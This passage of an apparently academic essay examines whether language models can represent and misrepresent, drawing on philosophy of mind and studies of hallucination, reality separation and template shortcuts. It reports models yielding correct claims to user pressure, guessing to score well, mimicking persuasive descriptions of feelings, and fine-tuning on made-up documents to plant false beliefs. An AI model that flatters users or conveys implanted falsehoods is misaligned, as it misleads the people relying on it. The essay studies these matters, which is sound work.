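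On these arguments, output can have meaning more easily, so its meaning is poor evidence of a mind. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and set aside whether Claude means anything by its words. If they and Grindrod are right, a chatbot can output the true sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" without believing it.

### Grounding the model's own states

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people have meant by grounding, including links to perception and action. They argue that the important one is referential grounding, which connects a model's internal state to the thing it is about. Like Dretske, they require the state to have a causal link to the world and a history that gives it the function of carrying information about the world. They propose that some language models meet this standard, especially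 those trained on human ratings. When raters reward answers for being true, they select for states that track the world and not merely how texts continue.

They also deny that a camera or a body is either necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. Defenders of the robot reply, by contrast, expected sensors and limbs to supply what Searle's program lacked. A camera adds a source of signals, but a state that responds to those signals still needs the function of standing for something. Text can also carry information about the world, though less directly, as the rain example showed.

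The weak point is what raters reward. Stone and Stojnić report that non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints him. Suppose many raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and mark "Canberra" down. Training would then strengthen a state because it indicates what raters believe, so on Dretske's account the state would come to represent the raters' opinions. A state that tracks those opinions earns the same reward as one that tracks the facts when the raters are right, and a higher reward when they are wrong.

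## Philosophical argument: being wrong and noticing it

When a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the internal state behind its answer is false if it represents which city is the capital, but may be true if it represents what raters believe. So we can't say whether a system is wrong until we know what its states are about, and philosophers have judged theories of content largely by how well they explain error.

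### Why beliefs must be able to be false

A state represents the world as being one way rather than another only if the state could be false. If a car's manual said that a warning light means "whatever made this light come on", the light could never mislead the driver, but he would learn nothing from it about the oil or the brakes.

Some beliefs, such as the belief that 7 and 5 make 12, cannot be false. But someone who believes this could also believe that 7 and 5 make 13, so the same kind of state can be mistaken. Desires can't be mistaken in this way, so the possibility of error is a test for beliefs.

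A state must do more than carry information before it can be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think of representation, describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as before, because each position of the object still produces a different visual state. If representing an object only meant carrying information about it, we would have no grounds for saying that she sees the object in the wrong place.

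### The disjunction problem

A state of a woman's brain, H, occurs whenever she sees a horse, but on dark nights it also occurs when she sees a cow. Intuitively, H means "horse", and on those nights she mistakes a cow for a horse. But if a state means whatever reliably causes it, H means "horse or cow on a dark night". H is then true when a cow causes it, and she has made no mistake. We could explain away any error like this by adding its cause to what the state means.

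Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related difficulty. The causes of a state like H form a chain in which the horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the woman's retina, and the image leads to H. A simple causal theory doesn't determine which of these causes H is about.

Choosing a state's most frequent cause doesn't settle what the state represents. A rabbit might bolt from a hundred harmless rustles for every fox, and the state that makes it run could still mean that a predator is near. Baker and colleagues note that frequent false alarms can be useful to an animal, because running from nothing is much less harmful than failing to run from a predator.

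### Four answers

Dretske held in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation" that a state means what it has the function of indicating. He recognised that this leaves the content of simple organisms' states unclear. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. If we move these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets guide them up towards the oxygen. We could say that the magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is, or that their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which they still do correctly.

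Dretske thought that a creature escapes this ambiguity if it can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. The woman can recognise a horse by its outline, its neigh or its hoofprints, and she could learn to recognise it by the sound of its harness. The horse is the only thing that all these signs have in common over time, so H means horse and not horse-like outline. A cow in the dark can trigger H through its outline, but the cow is not what the signs have in common, so H misrepresents it.

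Ruth Millikan looks instead at how the rest of the system uses a state. Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, describes her example of bee dances. Other bees fly where a dance directs them, and bees evolved to dance because this led their ancestors to nectar. A dance that sends bees to an empty meadow is therefore false. Similarly, if the woman brings carrots to the field whenever H occurs, and the habit succeeds only because horses eat them from her hand, H means horse.

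Functions can still be hard to determine. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving. On Millikan's approach, the state represents food, because snapping helps a toad only when it catches something to eat. If a toad snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, it has made a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander.

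Fodor's own answer is asymmetric dependence, which doesn't appeal to functions. Dark cows cause H only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, dark cows would too, but if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because of better lighting, horses would still cause it. H therefore means horse. One objection is that horses and dark cows both cause H through a horse-like outline. If horses came to look completely different, they would no longer cause H but horse-like outlines would, which suggests that H means the outline. Fodor also has to explain why the dependence runs this way without assuming that H already means horse.

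Nicholas Shea also appeals to functions but, as Landau and Keren explain, he doesn't require them to come from evolution. Learning and design can give a state a function too, if the state reliably helps the system succeed. The woman's H may have acquired its function over a few months, as she fed horses at the fence.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a person, which he called Swampman. If Swampman duplicated our woman, it would walk to the shop and ask for milk. But like the chance copy of the jay, it would have no history, so on the theories of Dretske and Millikan it would have no beliefs about the shop. Many people think this shows the theories are wrong. Millikan accepts the result and, according to Allen, holds that the duplicate might be conscious but would at first have no beliefs or desires. Shea agrees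 that its states would have no settled content at first, but says they could acquire content as it learned from its successes and failures. Fodor can credit it with beliefs at once, because asymmetric dependence concerns only what would cause its states now.

A trained language model is not a Swampman, and neither is a copy of it on a new server, because the same training produced the copy's weights. The closest equivalent to a Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly.

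### Being wrong without noticing

Millikan's theory implies that even trees can be wrong. Allen describes African acacias that respond to grazing antelope by putting more tannin, which can be poisonous, into their leaves. They also release ethylene gas, and acacias up to 50 yards downwind raise their own tannin within ten minutes. On Millikan's theory, the gas is about grazing animals, so if a botanist released ethylene from a canister, the trees downwind would be responding to a false alarm. Few people would conclude from this that trees have beliefs.

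A stricter test is whether a system can detect its own errors. This requires being able to make errors, but a system can be wrong without ever noticing. Le Verrier, for example, died believing in Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

Allen suggests that a representation has intentionality if the system that uses it can tell its content apart from reality. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone bends its metal coil by hand, it reacts as if the room had changed temperature. Allen contrasts it with some captive vervet monkeys. Males behaved less aggressively towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through glass. In other trials she watched through a one-way mirror, where they couldn't see her, and she was later aggressive towards the males that had mistreated her infant. After a few such experiences, the males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting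 with the infant. They seemed to have learned that they might be watched even when they couldn't see the mother, although Allen calls this evidence anecdotal.

### Concepts in animals

In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser (1991) asked what would show that an animal has a concept and not just the ability to sort things. In an earlier experiment, pigeons learned to peck a key when a picture contained a tree, and they could tell trees from similar-looking things such as celery. Allen and Hauser argue that sorting like this doesn't prove the pigeons have a concept of a tree, because a person could learn to pick out a car's distributor by its shape without having any idea what it does.

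Their other example is death. Some ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. They identify the dead by oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off, so they also carry away living ants daubed with it. People can also mistake the living for the dead, but they revise what they count as evidence of death. Since the invention of resuscitation, for example, doctors no longer assume that someone without a pulse is dead.

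Allen and Hauser propose playing a vervet mother a recording of her dead infant's distress call. If she looked towards the loudspeaker as usual, she would give no sign of a concept of death. If she searched anxiously, she might be surprised, or might think the infant was nearby. If she ignored the call, she might have understood that the infant was gone for good, or she might not have heard it.

Allen later turned the idea of revising evidence into a more general proposal in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, quotes its three conditions. It is reasonable to credit an organism with a concept of X, such as the concept of a tree, if it:

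1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so; and
3. can learn to discriminate better as a result of detecting them.

Allen presents the conditions as good grounds for attributing a concept. He compares them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is evidence of murder but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Parellada thinks the proposal makes more sense if the conditions are sufficient.

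A thermostat that corrects its own sensors is a problem for Parellada's reading. Suppose it has three temperature sensors, and when one disagrees with the other two, it ignores that reading and recalibrates the sensor. This thermostat discriminates cold rooms from warm ones, detects some of its own errors and becomes more accurate. Yet it has no more of a concept of cold than an ordinary thermostat does. Parellada could reply that a concept must be independent of the sensor readings that prompt it, but that would add a fourth condition. Allen's more modest reading is safer. Meeting the conditions is stronger evidence when a system can detect many kinds of error, including some that nobody designed it to detect.

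### Davidson's and Bickhard's demands

Davidson asked for more than Allen does. If a man believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none, he comes to think his earlier belief was false. Davidson argued that having any belief requires the concept of belief, and therefore the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what one believes. He also held that only creatures with language can have these concepts.

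Surprise seems to require less than Davidson demands. A dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and tries another spot has changed its view of where the bone is, and it can do so without thinking about its earlier view. As Parellada notes, Davidson's demand might also imply that people with language impairments have no beliefs, which is hard to accept.

Mark Bickhard's requirement, which lies between the two, is that a system must be able, at least in principle, to discover its own error in order to represent anything. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, give his argument against theories that base a state's content on its history. A frog's evolutionary past is outside the frog, so only an observer, not the frog, can compare what the frog's state is supposed to indicate with what is there. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, her state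 is about snakes because she could later find that the thing doesn't move or bite.

Bickhard also argues that history cannot affect what the frog does now. Dretske's account of learning suggests in reply that past success can explain why a state controls behaviour today. But this doesn't let the frog notice a mistake, so Bickhard's demand remains a separate test even if his argument against history fails.

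The three demands exclude different creatures:

| Creature | Allen's conditions | Bickhard's demand | Davidson's demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ants that remove nestmates by smell | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Pigeons that sort pictures of trees | Only the first shown | Not shown | Not met |
| Vervet monkeys | Probably met | Probably met | Not met |
| Infants who cannot yet talk | Met if they correct their own mistakes | Met if they can notice their own mistakes | Not met |
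| An adult who notices mistakes but soon forgets them | Third not met in the long run | Met | Met |

The vervet entries rely partly on the monkeys' alarm calls, which differ for leopards, eagles and snakes. Parellada reports that young vervets sometimes give the wrong call and improve with age. This improvement may not show that they notice their own errors, since the reactions of older monkeys could train them. Vervets also keep giving alarm calls when their companions have already seen the predator, so they seem to lack the concept of belief that Davidson requires, in addition to lacking language.

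Chatbots fluently use words such as "belief", "true" and "mistaken", which is the outward sign of what Davidson demands, but it is unclear whether they meet Allen's conditions. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence that it has noticed an error, because people often write apologies, which a chatbot can imitate. If a chatbot withdraws the true claim that 97 is prime when a user objects, as readily as it would withdraw a false claim, it is responding to the objection rather than to an error.

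### What a language model's states are for

Whether a language model can be wrong at all depends on what gives its states their content. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- The state carries information about the world.
- It helps cause the system's behaviour.
- It takes part in patterns of reasoning that we recognise from everyday psychology.
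- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- A process of selection produced it.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five conditions, mostly citing experiments on the models' activations. The first four conditions do not solve the disjunction problem. H could carry information about horses and dark cows, affect what the woman does and feature in her reasoning, and still mean either "horse" or "horse or dark cow". Goldstein and Levinstein note that even a structural match could hold between a state and several different things.

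Selection is more promising because it can give a state a function that the state may fail to perform. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They don't think it matters for content that mutations in evolution are random while the training algorithm moves the weights toward lower loss. Either process can give a system a goal that it may fail to reach.

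In pretraining, the loss depends on how well the model predicts the next token, but the model's states may still be about more than tokens. Similarly, natural selection favours toads that reproduce, but a toad's visual states are about prey, because they helped toads reproduce by detecting prey. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that a model can predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. But tracking the world helps prediction only if what people write reflects the facts.

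### A common misconception

Many people believe that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, although goldfish can remember things for months. Suppose, with invented figures, that "A goldfish's memory lasts about three" appears 100 times in a model's training text. The next word is "seconds" 70 times and "months" 30 times. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "seconds" 70% and "months" 30% has an average penalty of

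−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

A model that gives the true answer 90% and the false one 10% does much worse:

−0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9 ≈ 1.64

Pretraining will therefore produce a model that usually continues the sentence with "seconds". Whether the state behind this word is in error depends on the function we assign to it:

| Function of the state | What counts as success | Is "three seconds" an error? |
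| --- | --- | --- |
| To predict the next token | The text continues with "seconds" | Usually not |
| To earn reward | Raters prefer the answer | Only if the raters know better |
| To track the world | Goldfish forget after three seconds | Yes |

The model might do better than either of these two by taking the source into account. It could predict "months" in a biology textbook and "seconds" in a joke. It might then represent the truth about goldfish and still output "seconds" when continuing the joke. This would not be a mistake about goldfish or the text, just as an actor makes no mistake by speaking a false line.

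If the model has no state for the truth, a simple teleosemantic theory seems to imply that it isn't wrong about goldfish. The state behind "seconds" survived training because people write the word, and it would have survived whatever goldfish were like. That suggests the state represents what people write. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that theories like this one, which base content on what a state tracks, have difficulty allowing for regular errors, and she includes those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Perhaps, for example, nothing has colours, and our experiences of colour misrepresent things in the same way every time. A widespread misconception, such as the one about goldfish, is a similar case.

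A child who hears from everyone she knows that goldfish have a three-second memory also gets approval for repeating it. We still say she has a false belief about goldfish, because she uses it in dealing with them. She doesn't try to train her fish, and she is surprised when it learns to come for food. If an AI agent plans the care of an aquarium on the assumption that the fish forget everything, the plan will fail because the fish do remember things. Following Millikan, we could also say that the agent's state is false because it comes from a general mechanism whose function is to store truths. This works only if training kept the mechanism because its products usually matched the world, and not just because they matched the training text.

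### Credit scores and other models

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) apply a similar approach to AI systems. They defend externalism, the view that the content of a system's states depends partly on the system's history and surroundings. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on humans, and that we should abstract from the human details before applying them to machines. Their main example is an invented program, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. SmartCredit started as a general-purpose network, which its developers trained on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. So nobody could tell from the calculation alone what makes "550" a credit score.

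The history doesn't settle what counts as an error. Suppose the old assessors underrated people like Lucie, and she would have repaid the loan. Her score of 550 may be exactly right if SmartCredit's function is to match the assessors, but it is wrong if the function is to measure how likely she is to repay. The bank's use of the score supports the second function, though that use might give the score only derived intentionality, like that of a mislabelled map.

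Landau and Keren also argue that a match between two models' internal states can't show what the states represent or whether they are mistaken. Two models that learned about goldfish from the same websites, for example, could agree perfectly and share the misconception. Landau and Keren are replying to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that the internal states of different models become more alike as the models improve because they are all approximating one reality. Its supporters measure whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that much of the measured similarity disappeared after they corrected for chance matches, which become more common in larger models.

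Baker and colleagues show how a response can count as an error once we specify the task it serves. Suppose that a brain area responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, its activity represents "face or face-like outlet", so responding to an outlet is not an error. If its task is to identify other people, the same response is a misrepresentation. For a language model, though, we have to decide which task to judge it by, and its developers may have trained it for several.

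### Whether a correction is the system's own

Suppose developers notice the goldfish mistake and train the model until it answers "months". The model has improved, but Allen's third condition requires the improvement to result from the system detecting its own errors. In training, a program outside the network compares the output with a target and changes the weights. The network need not represent the difference between output and target. The pigeons were in a similar position, since the experimenters decided which pecks earned food.

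To count as noticing and correcting its own error, a system must treat something as showing that it was wrong and change its answer for that reason. The correction can still be its own if it had outside help. If a teacher tells the child that goldfish can remember things for months, the correction is hers if she takes this as a reason to give up her old belief. People's brains also adjust in ways they never notice, and we don't say a person has noticed an error every time a connection between brain cells changes.

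Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that a simple feed-forward network, which passes its input through its layers once, can't be wrong from its own perspective. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has only detected wrinkles. A language model in a conversation has more opportunity to notice an error, because it can respond to what it has already written. It might write that 91 is prime, later work out that 7 × 13 = 91, and withdraw the claim without anyone's help. That would be some evidence that it had detected its own error, but experiments on self-correction and on internal signals of error are needed to rule out mere imitation of people who correct themselves.

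Within that conversation, the instance could meet all three of Allen's conditions if it went on to classify other numbers more accurately. But the weights would stay the same, so the model could make the same mistake in the next conversation, much as the adult in the table forgets what he has noticed. Developers could make the improvement last by training the model on conversations in which it caught its own errors. The correction would then be only partly the model's own, because the developers would have made the lasting change.

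## Behavioural experiments: invented things and reworded questions

A language model learns from text in which people express beliefs, give reasons and admit mistakes. It can therefore produce the usual signs of an ability it lacks, which is the main difficulty for any test of its behaviour.

### The gaming problem

In 2022 a Google chatbot called LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". Lemoine came to believe that it could feel. Andrews and Birch (2023), in *What has feelings?*, argue that such statements should not persuade us. LaMDA's training text contained plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so it could produce a believable one whether or not it felt anything. In what they call the gaming problem, a system without feelings uses human writing to mimic behaviour that persuades people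 it has feelings, whether or not it intends to deceive them.

Physical behaviour can have the same problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The robot converts pressure into an expression modelled on a typical human response. The same worry doesn't arise for an octopus that nurses a wound, because octopuses don't learn from human writing what people find convincing.

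Andrews and Birch conclude that a sign of sentience loses its value as evidence once a system can game it, and that we should look at the computations inside the system instead. Their argument is about the capacity to feel, and it is weaker for beliefs and desires. A robot can grimace without feeling pain, but it can't keep getting new sums right without some way of adding. If a behaviour requires the ability we are testing for, a system that produces the behaviour must have the ability and can't merely be imitating it. Only someone who ties belief to consciousness has to say that no behaviour requires belief.

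Experimenters can make imitation less likely to succeed. They can invent items that the training text contains no answers about. They can pair each item with a control that differs in one respect, such as an invented mineral with a real one, to expose a system that responds to everything the same way. They can also ask a question in a form the system has not encountered with that subject, to expose a system that has only learned which kind of answer follows which kind of sentence.

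### Terms that nobody has used

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked language models about 62,411 terms and names for things that apparently do not exist. To make a term, their program blends parts of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", into a new word, "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with such blends, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, it joins a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer item such as "Wagner". Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, for every candidate and discarded any they found.

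Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing exists, what it means or refers to, and when and where it originated. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer abstained, for example by saying that the model didn't know of such a thing. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that did not abstain. Four people also judged a sample of 120 answers, and Gemini agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

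They tested 21 models in total, six of them on the full set. Those six were small open models, and their overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. On average, the six hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether a thing exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means. The table gives rates on a smaller set of invented names, in per cent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
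| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 48 | 20 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

The question "Where did the Battle for Wagner take place?" presumes that there was such a battle. When asked directly, GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rarely accepted that an invented thing existed, but it answered four out of five questions about where such things were. People seldom ask where a battle took place unless there was one, so the model might have taken the question as evidence of the battle, but this wouldn't have told it the location. If the model believes that there was no such battle, that belief has little influence on its answers to other questions, and an interpretationist who relied on it to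 predict them would usually be wrong.

Questions that presume a thing exists don't affect every model in this way. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to supply a date for an invented thing than to accept that it existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates for names hardly depended on the question, but its rate for invented terms rose from 3% when the model was asked whether a term existed to 35% when it was asked what the term meant.

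Some of the answers about meaning may be reasonable guesses. For example, one of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a skin condition, so a doctor might take the phrase to mean a rash caused by the drug. Jung and Gonen count any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination, including guesses like this. The rates for dates and places are harder to explain as reasonable guesses, because nobody can work out a date from the words "Battle for Wagner".

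A low hallucination rate isn't always a success either, because a model that claimed never to have heard of anything would have a rate of zero. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real things, and found that the models that abstained most often on invented things tended to abstain more often on real ones too. Llama 3.1 8B was one of them, so a general tendency to abstain may explain part of its low rate.

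They also compared invented things with rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across models and types of question, the abstention rate on invented things correlated strongly with the rate on rare real things (0.755) but only weakly with the rate on common ones (0.322). This suggests the models respond mainly to how unfamiliar a thing is and much less to whether it exists.

### Real, fictional and made-up

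Some things that don't exist are familiar, such as Sherlock Holmes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compare how well models separate real things from familiar fictions and from new inventions. They ask "Is e real or fictional?", where e is the name of the thing, and write the first words of the answer, "It is", for the model. Then they read off the probabilities that the model gives to the next word. The model's probability that e is real is

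p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

averaged over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Reality separation is the average of p(e) over 24 real things minus its average over 24 fictional or invented ones. A score of 1 means that the model separates them perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't separate them at all.

Each unreal thing is paired with a real thing of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. Suppose that after "Is olivine real or fictional? It is", a model gives "real" a probability of 0.76 and "fictional" 0.04 (these figures are invented). Then p(olivine) = 0.76/0.80 = 0.95. If the figures for orrenite are 0.06 and 0.54, p(orrenite) = 0.06/0.60 = 0.10, and the difference for this pair is 0.85. A model that tended to call every mineral real would have a high p for both, so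 the difference would be small.

Sutradhar and Roger found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a reality separation of 0.992 for familiar fictions and 0.938 for invented things. They were mainly interested in the effects of synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on made-up articles that take a false claim for granted. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, ran a similar test on two larger models. They distinguished real things, such as penicillin, from fictional ones, such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up ones, such as a supposed substance called tavoxidine. Their training documents described an AI model with a peculiar habit, such as promoting itself.

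| Model | Real vs fictional, before | After | Real vs made-up, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 0.386 | 0.874 | 0.314 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.865 | 0.503 | 0.780 | 0.226 |

The first row comes from Sutradhar and Roger and the other two from Nutter and colleagues. The two studies used different lists of things and different training documents, so only the changes within a row are comparable. In every row, the model's ability to separate real things from made-up ones fell more than its ability to separate real things from fictional ones. One explanation is that a model's original training data contains a lot of text that marks Hogwarts as fictional, whereas the only evidence against tavoxidine is that the data doesn't mention it. Training on many confident articles about things that don't exist would weaken this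 second kind of evidence more.

Training also raised Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter is real from 1% to 55%, although the training documents had nothing to do with him. It seems unlikely that the model had come to believe he exists. When Nutter and colleagues put a special tag at the start of each training document, the trained model's average probability that unrelated fictional things are real was 26%, compared with 52% without the tag. The tag presumably helped the model confine what it had learned to documents of that kind. Much of the original change may therefore have been in how the model answered rather than in its information about Harry Potter.

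The question is also weak because it doesn't allow the answer "I don't know". Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B gave invented things an average 0.8% probability of being real. That earns a high score, but someone who has never heard of orrenite has no good reason to be so sure that it isn't a mineral.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did allow a third answer. They asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 other statements, presented as facts, placed before the question. When those statements were about familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, the median model no longer accepted 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before.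 When they were about invented places, such as Norminsk, it no longer accepted just over half.

The models clearly respond differently to the two kinds of list. It's less clear that they lost any beliefs about Surat. Dies and colleagues counted the answer "neither true nor false" as giving up a statement, but a model might answer that way because a long list of facts about Norminsk is some reason to suspect that the whole exercise is made up.

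### Sherlock Holmes and orrenite

A model needs information about Sherlock Holmes in particular, including that he never lived, to treat him as fictional. Its answers should reflect that he lived in Baker Street, that Arthur Conan Doyle invented him and that nobody could ever have hired him. It can treat orrenite as unknown just by registering that it has no information about it. The tenant's ten-line script did something similar when it printed "not found", even though its search was not directed at her lease.

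The Holmes case therefore tests directedness, while the orrenite case is more a test of whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A model that invents a chemical formula for orrenite has made a mistake, but this doesn't show that its states can't be directed at things that don't exist. Le Verrier was wrong about the planet Vulcan, which doesn't exist, but his thoughts were still directed at it.

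Questions about Holmes bear on directedness, but so many writers have called him a fictional detective that a model could learn to repeat the phrase without keeping track of him at all. Questions about orrenite are harder to game, but a model can answer them correctly without being directed at anything in particular.

A story written for the experiment would combine the advantages of both. For example, a model could read a new story about a detective called Ada Crell, who has a limp and collects clocks. We could then refer to her only as "the clock collector" and ask whether she could chase a thief up a ladder, and whether the police could phone her for advice. As a control, we could present the same text as a news report about a living person. If the model kept track of her as a fictional person, it should give the same answer about the ladder in both versions, but different answers about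 the phone. PhantomBench and the two studies of reality separation mostly use names without a story, so they don't test this.

### Grammatical templates

Experimenters reword questions that a model can already answer to find out whether it responds to their meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, use a two-sided test like the one about Ann, Bob and the car. They suspect that models sometimes respond to a sentence's grammatical template (its sequence of parts of speech) without taking enough account of its meaning.

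Their example is "Where is Paris located?", to which the answer is France. A model should give the same answer to "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" but not to "Where is Paris undefined?" They also replace every word except "Paris" with a random one of the same grammatical type, which gives "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They report that a model still answered "France".

To study this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues created the shortcut on purpose. They trained OLMo 2, an open model that comes in several sizes, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own template. One template for countries was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". Facts about artistic genres had a different template with an equally vague meaning, so the words gave no clue to the subject but the grammar did. They then tested the model on facts in their usual template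 and in a template belonging to another subject. The table shows how often the largest version, with 13 billion weights, completed the sentence with the expected name:

| Version of the template | Usual template | Another subject's template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same type | 13% | 24% |
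| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The model failed both halves of the test. Its score fell from 94% to 40% when a fact was moved to another template with much the same meaning. Replacing words in the usual template with their opposites made no difference, although a sentence that denies a connection between Paris and France shouldn't end in "France". The model can't simply have memorised that Paris goes with France, because it would then have done equally well with both templates.

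Grammar alone doesn't explain the answers. When random words filled the usual template, the model gave the expected name only 13% of the time, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't typical of this experiment. The model seems to have relied on the template together with a more or less sensible sentence.

The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut when almost perfect correlations in its training data reward it. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect, so Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using templates from a public collection of instructions. One task was classifying the sentiment of tweets. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on familiar templates and 36% on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o mini scored 100% and 44%. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they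 can't confirm that it had trained on this collection.

Their way of deciding which templates were familiar creates a further problem. They counted a template as familiar for a given item if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. But some instructions are confusing, and a model that fails on one will probably fail again when a synonym replaces one of the words. The model would then do worse on "unfamiliar" templates even if it had never learned to associate grammar with a subject.

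A system that responds to meaning can also score high after the meaning changes. If the instructions around a tweet are garbled but the tweet is readable, classifying the tweet's sentiment may be a sensible guess at what the user wants. The test is fairer when the changed words make the old answer wrong, as when Bob sells the car to Ann instead of buying it from her.

These results leave open whether current models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such steps could help a model detect that "undefined" has replaced "located". But reasoning doesn't prevent every kind of mistake, since the reasoning models in PhantomBench described invented things more often than most of the others did. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B gave a place for an invented name 68% of the time, down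 from 80%. But at the higher setting it often ran out of space before finishing its answer, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers.

### Misleading failures and successes

A model can fail one of these tests even if it has the ability being tested. In PhantomBench, Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms when asked what they meant, while the 8B version explained 26%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at recognising unfamiliar words, so it may just be more willing to answer. Jung and Gonen cite research suggesting that training encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. A model may therefore explain a term without believing its explanation, as a student may guess in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers.

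We could check this by telling the model that a wrong answer loses five points and "I don't know" loses none. If it then abstains on the invented terms but still explains the real ones, it could already tell them apart. If it abstains on everything, it has only become more cautious. If nothing changes, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may have ignored the scoring rule.

A model can pass these tests by using a shallow cue. Some of the names in PhantomBench are ungrammatical, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", so a model could reject them for their odd word order without checking whether it knew of any such conference. Sutradhar and Roger reduce this problem by matching names more closely. They pair an invented bird, *Lophura brennae*, with the real *Lophura nycthemera*. Both names begin with the same real genus and end in plausible Latin, so their form is little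 help in telling which is real. A model that got many such pairs right would have to use something other than form, though that might only be how often it had seen each name. Researchers have looked for a signal of this kind in models' activations.

Publishing a test also makes it easier to game. Sutradhar and Roger print their full list of invented things next to the real ones, so a later model could learn from their paper that orrenite doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen plan to release both their terms and the program that generates them, so other researchers could make new ones.

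## Behavioural experiments: coherent belief, choice and correction

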